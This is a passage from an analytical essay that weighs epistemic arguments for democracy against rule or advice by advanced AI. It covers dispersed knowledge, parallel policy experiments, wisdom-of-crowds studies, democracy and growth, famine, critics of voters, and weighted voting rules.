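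Tabarrok's argument assumes that no AI gets far ahead of the rest. A superintelligence in an economy of much weaker agents might predict them quite well. An AI that already ruled could also restrict the other agents or take over their work instead of predicting them. And if rival AIs do make central planning hopeless, many machines would run the economy, and people may have no more say in it than before.

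### What AI weakens

AI has most clearly weakened the claim that knowledge is dispersed. Tills, phones and sensors now record facts that once stayed in a shopkeeper's head, and an AI can combine these records on a scale that no planning board could. The claim still holds for facts that nobody has recorded. What the resident remembers about the flooding is one such fact, until somebody asks her about it or measures the water level with a gauge over a winter.

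The claim about speed is also much weaker than in 1945, because a record of a sale can now reach headquarters within seconds. The remaining argument mostly supports using fast local machines.

Tacit knowledge is a harder case. Polanyi thought that no schooling in the theory of the motor car could replace a driver's skill. He may have been right about schooling, but self-driving cars have learned the skill from examples, without anyone writing it down. An AI might learn to recognise a dishonest borrower in the same way. Cosmos Institute replies that somebody first has to decide what to record, so the data already depend on human judgment, and that the bank manager notices more because her own reputation is at risk. These points may explain why present systems miss things, but they give little reason to think that a superintelligence with cameras, years of experience and the chance to ask its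 own questions would always do worse. The manager's more durable advantage is that the borrower may talk to her but refuse to talk to a machine.

The claim that choosing creates knowledge holds up best, though the Walkman is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, backed the Walkman because he had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach. He guessed that people would want it before sales confirmed this, and a more observant AI might have guessed it too. But neither could have been sure until people had bought and used it. An AI can run such a trial as well as a company can, but real people still have to make the choices.

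### What people want

A superintelligent doctor would know far better than a patient what each treatment does, but the patient may still know better whether she would accept some pain in return for another year with her grandchildren. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves treat preferences as a kind of knowledge that machines may never learn perfectly.

An AI could nonetheless predict many preferences very well, so the important question is what people can add to its predictions. Suppose a million patients each need one of two treatments, and an AI correctly predicts which one 97% of them would prefer, leaving 30,000 errors. If asking each patient one question reduced the error rate to 1%, 20,000 more people would get the treatment they wanted. There is less to gain by asking as predictions improve, but asking takes so little effort that it can remain worthwhile even with an excellent predictor.

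Asking patients is still different from letting them decide. People may think more carefully about a choice that will take effect than about a survey question, and may correct the choice when they find they were wrong. This difference matters less when people badly misjudge the consequences. A patient who refuses a treatment because she mistakenly believes it will blind her is wrong about the means, and respecting her refusal may leave her with an outcome she would hate. The argument from dispersed knowledge therefore supports giving people the final say on what they want much more strongly than on how to get it.

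People also struggle to report preferences they have not formed yet, such as the support for same-sex marriage that many Americans later developed in Fuerstein's example. An AI could forecast such changes from the experience of similar people, but it would have much less evidence where nobody had lived under anything similar, such as a constitution for a settlement in another star system.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, the political philosopher Innerarity (2024) argues that algorithms find efficient ways to reach goals already set, while politics has to decide what the goals should be. Data about people's behaviour mostly show what they want as consumers. A man who gambles every night may vote to close the casinos, but an AI that had only his bank records would conclude that he wanted more casinos. Innerarity adds that predictive systems are conservative because they assume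 the future will resemble the past, while people sometimes want to break with it.

He is right that behaviour is an unreliable guide to what people would endorse. But an advanced AI need not rely on behaviour alone. It could ask the man about the casinos, learn that he wishes he had never started gambling, and help him think through what to do about it. Innerarity's claim that the people must set society's goals, however much data anyone processes, rests partly on legitimacy, which is not decisive on the outcome-centred reading. That reading leaves room for a narrower claim. If people form their goals by arguing about them and trying to live by them, then a government that skips the argument has no settled goals to discover, however good its data.

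### Local decisions and majority votes

At most, the argument from dispersed knowledge supports letting people decide about the things they know. Hayek's conclusion was about markets, where each person decides separately. An election produces one decision for everybody, which can conflict with the decisions people would make separately.

Suppose a country of 10 million voters holds a referendum on where to put the clinic in a town of 5,000. The townspeople know that one of the sites floods, but they are only 0.05% of the electorate. Unless they persuade other voters to care, their votes will hardly affect the result. A town meeting would use their knowledge much better, and so might a national AI that had asked them. Hayek's argument against planning boards applies equally to the referendum in this case.

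Votes can also waste knowledge within a town. If 60% of residents need a clinic that opens in the mornings and 40% need one that opens in the evenings, a majority vote leaves everyone with a morning clinic. Two smaller clinics with different hours would let each resident act on what she knows about her own working day. A yes-or-no ballot also doesn't record how much the decision matters to each voter, whereas prices at least partly reflect this, because people pay more for what they want more.

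But prices give more weight to people with more money. A rich person with a mild preference can outbid a poor person with an urgent need, so a market may use everyone's knowledge and still produce a bad outcome. Many decisions also cannot be divided into separate local ones. Each household may know best how to heat its own home, but its smoke affects other people, and no household can choose its own climate. In the extreme case, one laboratory could decide for the whole world by releasing a technology that nobody can later withdraw. Innerarity similarly argues that people's separate choices as consumers do not add up to a decision about what kind of society they want.

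When a single decision has to cover everyone, dispersed knowledge is a good reason to collect evidence from everyone affected, but it does not show that a majority should then decide. When a decision can be divided among people, dispersed knowledge is a reason for any ruler to delegate. An AI that ruled the world could leave people free to choose their own doctors, homes and work, while an elected majority could take those choices away.

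## Testing the argument from many parallel experiments

People who are free to choose their own homes and work can also try different ways of living and copy the ones that succeed. According to the argument from distributed discovery, many people deciding separately will find more good options, and abandon fewer of them by mistake, than one decider would. In Hong and Page's model, everyone can see immediately whether a solution is an improvement. But the effects of a new pension system or way of raising children take years to appear, and they can be hard to tell from luck.

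### From Mill to Popper

Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people should be free to try "different experiments of living" as long as they do not harm others. He thought nobody could know in advance which ways of life were worth adopting, and that what helps one person may hinder another. He also wanted the state to collect and circulate the results of many trials, so each experimenter could learn from the rest. In later models, separate trials and shared results can work against each other.

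Anderson (2006), in *The Epistemology of Democracy*, builds on Dewey, who extended the idea of experiment from private life to legislation. She compares his account with the jury theorem and Hong and Page's theorem, and prefers it because it makes sense of three features of democracy: the variety of participants, the mixture of discussion and voting, and feedback through elections and protests. On this account, people hurt by a bad law complain, and the next election gives the government a reason to listen. This explains how a democracy could notice its mistakes, but it doesn't show how often democracies do so or whether a well-run autocracy would do worse. Schwartzberg calls for more empirical testing of epistemic democrats' claims.

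The philosopher Karl Popper argued that the main point of democracy is to correct errors. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he proposed that we ask how to organise institutions so that bad rulers can't do too much damage, instead of asking who should rule. His answer was a system in which people can dismiss a government without bloodshed, and in which governments make reforms small enough for everyone to trace their effects. This could matter even to someone who cares only about outcomes. If a wise dictator adopts one bad policy and keeps it for 30 years, while an electorate adopts two equally bad ones in turn and drops each after five, the dictator's people live with bad policy for three times as long.

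### Five communities and a new policy

Suppose an old policy succeeds in 50% of trials. A new one succeeds in 60%, but nobody knows this yet. A decider tries the new policy 10 times and drops it if it fails in more than half of the trials. The probability of this mistake is

Σ C(10, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(10 − k), for k from 0 to 4 ≈ 0.17

If five communities each run their own 10 trials and decide separately, the probability that all of them drop the policy is about 0.17⁵, or roughly 0.01%. One decider who pools 50 trials and applies the same rule drops it about 6% of the time.

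| Arrangement | Chance that the better policy disappears everywhere | Average share of communities that keep it |
|---|---|---|
| One decider, 10 trials | 17% | 83% |
| One decider, 50 pooled trials | 6% | 94% |
| Five separate deciders, 10 trials each | 0.01% | 83% |

The last column shows that, immediately after the trials, people are more likely to live under the better policy if one decider has pooled the evidence. The five communities gain an advantage only later, because those that kept the policy go on producing results. Over another 100 trials, a policy that succeeds 60% of the time has only about a 2% chance of failing more often than not, so the communities that dropped it can see their mistake and readopt the policy. If the communities never look at one another's results, they do no better on average than the single decider with 10 trials.

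Separate decisions also make it more likely that a bad policy survives somewhere. If the new policy succeeded only 40% of the time, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one of the five communities kept it, compared with 10% for the decider who pools 50 trials. This risk is tolerable when the damage stays in one community that can reverse its decision, but not when the damage could spread around the world.

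### Exploration and the division of labour

James March, who studied organisations, called using the best option found so far "exploitation" and trying others "exploration". In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), he argued that exploitation tends to crowd out exploration because its rewards come sooner and are more certain. He also simulated an organisation with a set of official beliefs, which he called its code. Members gradually adopted the code, while the code changed to reflect the beliefs of members whose views were more accurate than the code. Organisations whose members adopted the code slowly ended up with more accurate beliefs, because the members kept disagreeing for long enough to improve it.

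Ambition can also lead people to try different approaches. The philosopher Philip Kitcher showed in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that scientists who want credit may divide themselves among rival approaches better than scientists who each pursue whichever looks most promising. Suppose one approach to a problem has a 60% chance of success and another has an independent 30% chance, however many laboratories work on them. If all ten laboratories choose the first, the chance of a solution is 60%. If they split between the two, it is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 72%. A laboratory sharing credit for the first approach with nine others can expect 6% of a prize, or 30% if it alone switches to the second, so the desire for credit is enough to make some laboratories switch.

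### When sharing results ends the search early

In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) asked how widely scientists should share their results. In his simulations, communities were sometimes more reliable when their members knew less about one another's experiments, though they took longer to agree.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Five communities each think there is a 60% chance that a new policy succeeds 60% of the time, and a 40% chance that it succeeds only 40% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, each success multiplies the odds in the policy's favour by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5. The policy does succeed 60% of the time, but the first community by bad luck gets two successes and eight failures, while the others get five of each. If everyone sees all the results, their confidence in the 60% success rate falls to about 12%. They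 all drop the policy, so they get no new evidence that could correct them.

Now suppose the communities form a ring, and each sees only its own results and those of its two neighbours. The unlucky community and its neighbours abandon the policy, but the other two are still 60% confident and carry on. Once one of the unlucky community's neighbours has seen six more successes than failures, it returns to the policy. With typical luck, this would take about three more rounds of ten trials, and the good policy could then spread back round the ring.

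*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman 2009) describes how most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers after a large 1954 study failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and turned out to be right. Zollman found that either limited information or very strong prior beliefs can keep alternatives under consideration for long enough. In his example, a community that was initially 99% confident would still be about 90% confident after an unlucky run of results, and would continue. But scientists with both limited information and very strong beliefs may never agree.

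*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) shows that the benefit of less communication depends heavily on the model's settings, so it would be rash to base a constitution on the ring. The benefit appears mainly when a small community has to separate two nearly equal options using little data, and real communities seldom know whether they are in that situation. The benefit of keeping several options open for a while is much more robust. The philosopher Jingyi Wu finds another way to get it, which is for members of a group to copy any solution better than their own. Such groups can outperform groups whose members always copy the best solution, provided that they don't copy too often.

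### A planner could run the same trials

The obvious objection is that the benefit in all these models comes from parallel search, which a single decider can also do. A patient planner could try the new policy in five districts, judge each district separately, and abandon the policy only if all five trials went badly. The probability of abandoning it would again be about 0.01%. The planner could also choose the districts at random and give each a different version, whereas five independent towns might all choose the same fashionable one. Kitcher compares scientists' choices with the division of labour that someone organising the whole community would want.

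One reply is that planners stop experiments that embarrass them. Popper thought that even a benevolent dictator would have trouble learning whether his measures worked, because people who live under an authoritarian government are reluctant to complain. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the planner cancels the whole programme because success would show that his earlier policy was a mistake. The new policy then disappears everywhere at least 5% of the time, however many districts he includes. If five local governments each had a 30% chance of cancelling their own trial for a bad reason, and the reasons were unrelated, all five would drop the policy only about 1% of the time, even after allowing for unlucky results.

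This is a good reply, but it supports having several independent authorities rather than giving everyone a vote. Five hereditary governors would produce the same figure, though they would lose the advantage if they all belonged to one party whose leader could cancel all the trials. The planner could try to gain the same advantage by giving each district a legal right to continue its trial, but if he really cannot revoke that right, he no longer holds all the power.

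Another reply is that only the people affected can report some results. A planner can count how many patients a new clinic treats, but he has to ask residents whether a rebuilt neighbourhood feels lonely. Anderson uses Bina Agarwal's research on community forestry groups in India and Nepal, where men made most of the rules while women gathered most of the firewood. When a group closed a forest, women had to walk further or break the rules, and a committee that left them out could easily miss this. But the men could have asked the women without giving them a vote. The reply is stronger when people are afraid to answer honestly or the planner has no reason to act on their answers. Letting people vote him out by secret ballot helps with both problems, so this reply depends largely on the reply about embarrassment.

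The third reply is that people can try some ways of life only by choosing them. A planner who fills a monastery by lottery learns how conscripts feel about it, but not what monastic life offers a believer. The same is true of most marriages, religions and artistic movements. Volunteers are also imperfect evidence, because a way of life that suits them might make other people miserable. Still, a planner who forbade these voluntary experiments would lose information he could not get otherwise. Like the argument from dispersed knowledge, this reply supports individual liberty much more strongly than majority rule.

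Parallel trials are also impossible when there is only one of something to experiment on, such as the Earth's atmosphere. If any decider's trial produces lock-in, no one can run further trials.

### AI and the variety of trials

AI could make trials cheaper and comparisons more accurate, but it could also lead people to try the same things. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from an AI. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, so each writer had a reason to use the AI, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

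Science shows signs of the same pattern. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI use was associated with a fall of about 5% in the range of topics scientists studied. Most of the papers that used AI relied on older kinds of machine learning, which work best where data are plentiful, so the finding may not apply to AI systems that can collect their own data. The story experiment gave everyone ideas from the same source, so a greater variety of AIs or prompts might have made the stories less alike.

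March's model plausibly explains this. An AI adviser that everybody consults is like his organisational code, and if people adopt its views quickly, they stop producing the different views it could have learned from. A planner could counter this by telling the AI to give different advice in different districts, although some people might resent getting what looked like worse advice.

AI may also weaken the rewards that lead researchers to try different approaches. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result because of rumours that an AI had proved one of the biggest problems in their field. A researcher who expects a machine to solve a problem first has less reason to spend years on an unlikely approach. Disputes over credit could have a similar effect. Experts cited by Scientific American say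 that two of the most exciting results OpenAI announced in August 2026 used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

### How many searches found the enzyme system?

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had discovered an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system consists of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA and a repeating pattern of DNA beside the enzyme's gene. About 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a genetic database. Anthropic estimates that this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The company suspects the system could lead to a new gene-editing tool, but nobody has established what it does, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work.

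Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says the group had used Claude for three of those years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on this information. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's unpublished work. Both sides accept that scientists already knew about the enzyme, so the dispute is about the surrounding system.

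If Anthropic is right, two independent searches reached the same result, and the AI's search was much faster. But if Mestre's suspicion is right, there was only one search, and the AI's success is little evidence of what it could find without him. The same problem would arise in the policy example if five communities reported separate successes but had all taken their plans from one adviser. Even an unfounded suspicion could lead researchers to withhold promising results from AI systems, which would slow the sharing that Mill wanted.

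### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 groups of results, all from an unreleased AI model. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. No community of human mathematicians could explore so many problems so quickly.

Much of the output remains unverified. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a single wrong sign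 undid these three apparently separate results, invalidating an argument in one paper and a construction in two others that depended on it, and OpenAI also revised 14 more papers. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some contain possibly serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Without that list, other people may repeat the same failed searches.

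Formal checking can keep up with some of this work. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, and two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified it about a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge did not publish a human-readable version, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he admitted he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. People still have to check that the code proves the right statement. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes result,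 about the equations for fluid motion, did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen nevertheless thinks the code contains a genuine solution, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports.

In mathematics, an AI can propose a proof and a program such as Lean can check it without any input from the public. No comparable program can check whether a new pension system is a good one. An AI could draft thousands of versions in an afternoon and use simulations to discard most of them, but people would have to live under the remaining few for years, and report honestly how they were doing, before anyone could be confident which was best.

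## Checking the record of real crowds and governments

Researchers have tested collective judgment by asking crowds questions with known answers and by comparing countries that hold free elections with countries that don't. The experiments isolate what a crowd knows, but nobody in them holds any power. The country comparisons involve governments that do, but it is hard to tell how much voters' knowledge contributes because democracies differ from dictatorships in so many ways.

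### From one ox to a thousand questions

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton described a competition at an English livestock show, where people paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter. In *Revisiting Francis Galton’s Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) used Galton's papers to correct his figures. The dressed ox weighed 1,197 pounds. The median of the 787 usable guesses was 1,208, and the mean was exactly 1,197. Galton preferred the median on democratic grounds, because a majority of the guessers would have rejected any other figure as too high or too low. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds. Because the errors cancelled out completely in the mean, the diversity prediction theorem implies that a typical guesser was wrong by about the same amount.

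This crowd had several advantages. It included butchers and farmers, the fee discouraged jokers, and prizes rewarded good guesses. The contest is also a single case, which might never have become famous if the crowd had been wrong.

In *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid selecting only cases where crowds succeed. They asked nearly 2,000 people online 1,000 questions on 50 subjects, ranging from the ages of celebrities to the emotion on a face. The crowd's answer was the median for numerical questions and the most popular choice for the others. On an average question, it beat about 65% of the individual answers. Over all 20 questions on a subject, it beat about 85% of the participants, because even good individuals sometimes did badly. The crowd was a better guide than a randomly chosen member, as the jury theorem predicts, but on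 an average question about a third of the members did better.

### What happens when people see one another's answers

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12, answered each question five times, and earned money for accuracy. For some questions, they saw the group's average or everyone's estimates between rounds. Their answers then converged and they grew more confident, but the group did not become significantly more accurate. A minister who consulted such a group would be reassured by its agreement and confidence, although neither would be evidence that it was right.

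The crowd's accuracy also depended on how the researchers averaged the answers. The border between Switzerland and Italy is 734 kilometres long. The ordinary mean of the students' guesses was 1,959, because a few guessed enormous numbers. The geometric mean, which reduces the effect of such guesses, was 338. Over all the questions, the ordinary mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate only 21% of the time, while the geometric mean was closer 77% of the time.

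*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) calls the Zurich finding surprising because earlier research had found that feedback improves estimates. Becker, Brackbill and Centola ran a larger experiment (*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, 2017; also described in Becker's 2018 thesis). They placed 1,040 people in networks of 40 and gave another 320 no information about others' answers. In the equal networks, everyone saw the average estimate of the same number of neighbours. In the centralised networks, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else.

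After two rounds of revision in the equal networks, the error of the group's mean had fallen by 10% and the average individual's error by 23%, even though the spread of opinion had shrunk by 43%. Accurate people changed their answers less than inaccurate people did, so they pulled the group towards the truth. When people revised their answers alone, the group's mean did not improve significantly. In the centralised networks, the error of the mean fell by 43% if the central person's first estimate pulled the group in the right direction, but otherwise it rose.

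Equal influence is not always best. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the two above. Concentrated influence tended to help when a few people made wildly high guesses, because a typical person at the centre of the group kept the others from following them. It tended to do harm when there were no such extremes. The advantage of concentrated influence probably doesn't extend to yes-or-no referendums, where each vote counts once and an absurd guess can't distort the result, but the danger of a misleading opinion leader does.

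### Small groups and good forecasters

None of these participants could argue with one another. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2017), Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked 5,180 people at a public event to estimate eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed four of the questions in groups of five, with a minute to agree on each answer. The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's independent answers. Estimates hardly improved when people reconsidered the questions they hadn't discussed, so a second chance to think can't explain the difference.

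One group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' first estimates. The gain appeared only when the researchers combined the answers of several groups. Discussion made the estimates within each group more alike but made different groups' answers less alike, so the groups' errors could still cancel out. A smaller laboratory experiment by the same team had similar results, but Stafford notes in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* that a minute is very little time for a discussion, and he would like another team to replicate the finding. If the finding holds for political questions, a government could learn more from a few separate citizens' panels than from a national poll.

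Small groups may also do better at choosing between options. In *The wisdom of (smaller) crowds* (2016), Mirta Galesic and her colleagues found that groups of about five to seven are likely to outperform larger ones at tasks such as picking the right diagnosis. The jury theorem predicts this for questions that mislead most people.

Choosing who is in the crowd can help further. Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes research by Jack Soll, Richard Larrick and Albert Mannes that used professional economists' forecasts going back to 1968. The researchers recommend averaging only the best judges' estimates when past performance shows who those judges are. A "select crowd" of about five is often enough.

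The best-known evidence that past performance identifies good judges comes from the Good Judgment Project. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran it in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections, wars and currency crises. Each year the project named roughly the top 2% "superforecasters" and put them into special teams. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status the following year, whereas nearly all would have lost it if their success had been luck.

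Volunteer forecasters and intelligence analysts with access to secrets did about equally well when both groups used prediction markets, according to a 2022 review by Arb Research. Some accounts say that superforecasters beat the analysts by 30%, but Arb Research noted that this comparison used a better method of combining forecasts for the volunteers than for the analysts.

The project found its superforecasters by letting almost anyone enter, and many had no special credentials. This supports searching widely for talent, but not giving everyone an equal vote on the forecast. The evidence also covers only questions that were resolved quickly, usually within a year. Tetlock's earlier work found that the accuracy of experts' political predictions approached chance about five years ahead, and nobody has a comparable record of predicting a constitution's effects over a century.

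### Democracy and growth

Dictatorships and democracies differ in wealth, history and geography, so simply comparing their average incomes would show very little. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu and two colleagues instead compared countries with their own pasts, using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic during a slump, and a later recovery could make democracy look better than it is. The team therefore took account of GDP in the previous four years. Their main estimate of the long-run effect is

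β / (1 − ρ) = 0.787 / (1 − 0.963) ≈ 21%

where β is the immediate percentage increase in GDP per person after a country becomes democratic, and ρ measures how much of an increase lasts from year to year. The immediate effect is less than 1%. The famous figure of about 20% comes from adding up its consequences over decades, and it is sensitive to ρ. If ρ were 0.95, the long-run effect would be about 16%.

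The main objection is that countries don't become democratic at random. A peace settlement, for instance, could bring both elections and growth. The team got similar results when it used waves of democratisation in neighbouring countries to predict which countries would change, but such waves could affect growth in other ways, such as through trade. Chen, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2019) later corrected a statistical bias and got a larger effect, while Eberhardt (2022) allowed the effect to differ between countries and found a smaller average effect of around 10%. Official statistics may also understate democracy's advantage. Martínez (2022) compared reported growth with night-time lights seen from space and estimated that autocracies exaggerate their growth by about 35%. A positive average effect therefore seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

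Even 20% is small compared with the differences among dictatorships. Singapore and South Korea grew very fast under authoritarian governments, while Mobutu ruined Zaire's economy. Almeida and Ferreira (2002) found that growth varies more among less democratic countries, from country to country and from year to year. Jones and Olken (2005) studied 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. Growth tended to change after an autocrat's death but not after a democratic leader's, which suggests that leaders matter more when they face fewer constraints. Autocracies are also poorer on average and often depend on one export, so their rulers don't account for all of the extra variation.

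On Greaves's expected-value reading, a wide spread of results is not bad in itself, but it becomes dangerous if a very bad ruler can do irreversible harm.

### Famine and the fear of losing office

The economist Amartya Sen claimed in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no functioning democracy has ever suffered a famine. India had a famine in Bengal in 1943, under British rule, but none of that kind after independence. China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed perhaps 30 million people. Sen argues that elections and a free press give governments a strong incentive to prevent mass starvation, and that governments also learn of it through free reporting. Chinese officials had exaggerated their harvests so much that the central government believed it had 100 million more tonnes of grain than it did.

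Sen's claim that famines do not occur in functioning democracies depends on how both terms are defined. Olivier Rubin (2009) challenged it by citing food crises in Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Most democracies have also been too rich to be at much risk of famine. Elections did far less to reduce ordinary hunger. Sen and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that because India's normal death rate was higher than China's, it had as many extra deaths every eight years or so as China had in its whole famine.

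Sen's evidence is good evidence for elections, but not for the wisdom of voters. Indian voters, who knew no better than Chinese officials how to move grain, only had to recognise that people were starving and be able to dismiss the government. Elections can improve decisions because voters know something useful, or because leaders who fear removal make better use of what they and their experts know. We can't tell from a 20% gain in GDP which effect produced it, and the jury theorems and the argument from cognitive diversity concern only what a group knows or finds out.

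A few studies come closer to separating the two. Besley and Burgess (2002) found that Indian states gave out more food and relief after crop failures and floods where newspaper circulation was higher and elections were more competitive. Ferraz and Finan (2011) found from audits of Brazilian towns that mayors who could stand for re-election misappropriated 27% less money than mayors in their final term. Both kinds of mayor had similar voters, so most of this gap is probably due to incentives. These findings support Popper's case for being able to dismiss a government.

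In an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages, Olken (2010) had some choose local projects by direct vote and others through meetings of representatives. Villagers were much happier with the projects after a direct vote, although the two methods selected fairly similar ones. Their satisfaction counts as a benefit on the outcome-centred reading, but it is not evidence that they chose better projects.

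### The case against the voters

Several critics think voters' mistakes are worse than ignorance because they tend in one direction, so they don't cancel out in a large electorate. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan compared the answers of 1,510 Americans and 250 economists in a 1996 survey. The public blamed economic problems on foreign aid, for example, which economists thought hardly mattered. Most of the gap between the two groups remained after he adjusted for income, job security and ideology.

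The weak point in Caplan's argument is that he treats the economists' consensus as the correct standard, when economists can share errors too. Later research on Chinese imports found that some American towns lost more jobs, for longer, than most economists had expected, so the public's fear of trade had some basis. Caplan's argument is much stronger on foreign aid, which is a tiny part of the federal budget.

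Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that voters can't even punish bad governments reliably. Their most famous example is a series of shark attacks off New Jersey in 1916, after which President Wilson lost about three percentage points in the beach counties. They also estimate that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet. The shark attacks are poor evidence for their argument, though. Fowler and Hall (2018) examined many more fatal attacks and found little sign of a general effect on elections. They also showed that the New Jersey result depended on debatable choices in the analysis.

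Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Fear of losing office gives leaders a strong reason to act against a famine that everyone can see, but much less reason to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened yet. If that disaster would be irreversible, there may be no later election in which voters can punish them.

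In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan concludes that epistocracy might do better than democracy. One of his proposals keeps universal voting but asks every voter to take a short test of political knowledge. Statisticians would then estimate how a population with the same mix of incomes, races and other characteristics would have voted if everyone had scored full marks. This answers the complaint that knowledgeable voters tend to be richer and whiter, at least for the characteristics the statisticians measure. But a ruling party would have a strong incentive to write the test to its own advantage, much as officials in the American South used literacy tests to stop black citizens from voting. No modern epistocracy exists whose results could be compared with a democracy's.

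Brazil's switch to electronic voting provides some evidence about what happens when less educated people gain influence. Until the 1990s, voters had to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot, and many ballots were invalid. Electronic machines made valid votes easier to cast, and Fujiwara (2015) found that they in effect gave a vote to more than a tenth of those who turned out, mainly less educated people. State spending shifted towards health care, and less educated mothers made more prenatal visits and had fewer underweight babies. Brennan's test would probably have reduced these voters' influence. The finding shows that an electorate can get better results from a government by including people who know less about politics. It doesn't show that these voters understood health policy, since the results may have improved because they knew their own needs or because politicians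 now needed their votes.

### People on both sides of every comparison

The crowd in Simoiu and colleagues' study beat most individuals like its members, and the superforecasters beat other volunteers. Democracies grew faster than countries under human autocrats, who steal, grow old and surround themselves with frightened officials. None of these results measures what a crowd could add to a superintelligence or how an AI government would perform. An AI ruler might lack an autocrat's faults or have worse ones that no country has experienced.

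The record of governments is more informative about small-group rule with AI advice, because humans would still hold the power. An excellent adviser would have told Mao how much grain there was, but would not have given him any reason to fear the people who were starving.

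## Weighing an AI's judgment against a crowd's

Suppose a large majority votes for one option and a very accurate AI recommends the other. We have no long record of such disagreements, but we can calculate how much weight each side deserves. That weight depends on how often the AI and the voters are right, and on how much the voters tend to make the same mistakes.

### Weights for unequal judges

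Condorcet's theorem gives everyone one vote. When some judges are much better than others, the rule with the best chance of finding the better of two options gives each judge a weight of

w = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the judge's competence. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, trace this rule to a 1982 paper by Nitzan and Paroush. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the judge's odds of being right, which are 99 to 1 for an AI that is right 99% of the time and 1.5 to 1 for a voter who is right 60% of the time.

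Suppose that options A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes, and that the judges err independently. A vote for A from a judge who is right with probability p is p/(1 − p) times as likely if A is better as it is if B is better, so it multiplies the odds in favor of A by that factor. A vote for B divides the odds by the same factor. Because the judges err independently, we can combine all their votes this way, and A is the better bet if the final odds exceed 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication and division into addition and subtraction, so we can give each vote a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), add up the weights on each side, and choose the option with the larger total. A judge who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, since his vote for A is evidence for B.

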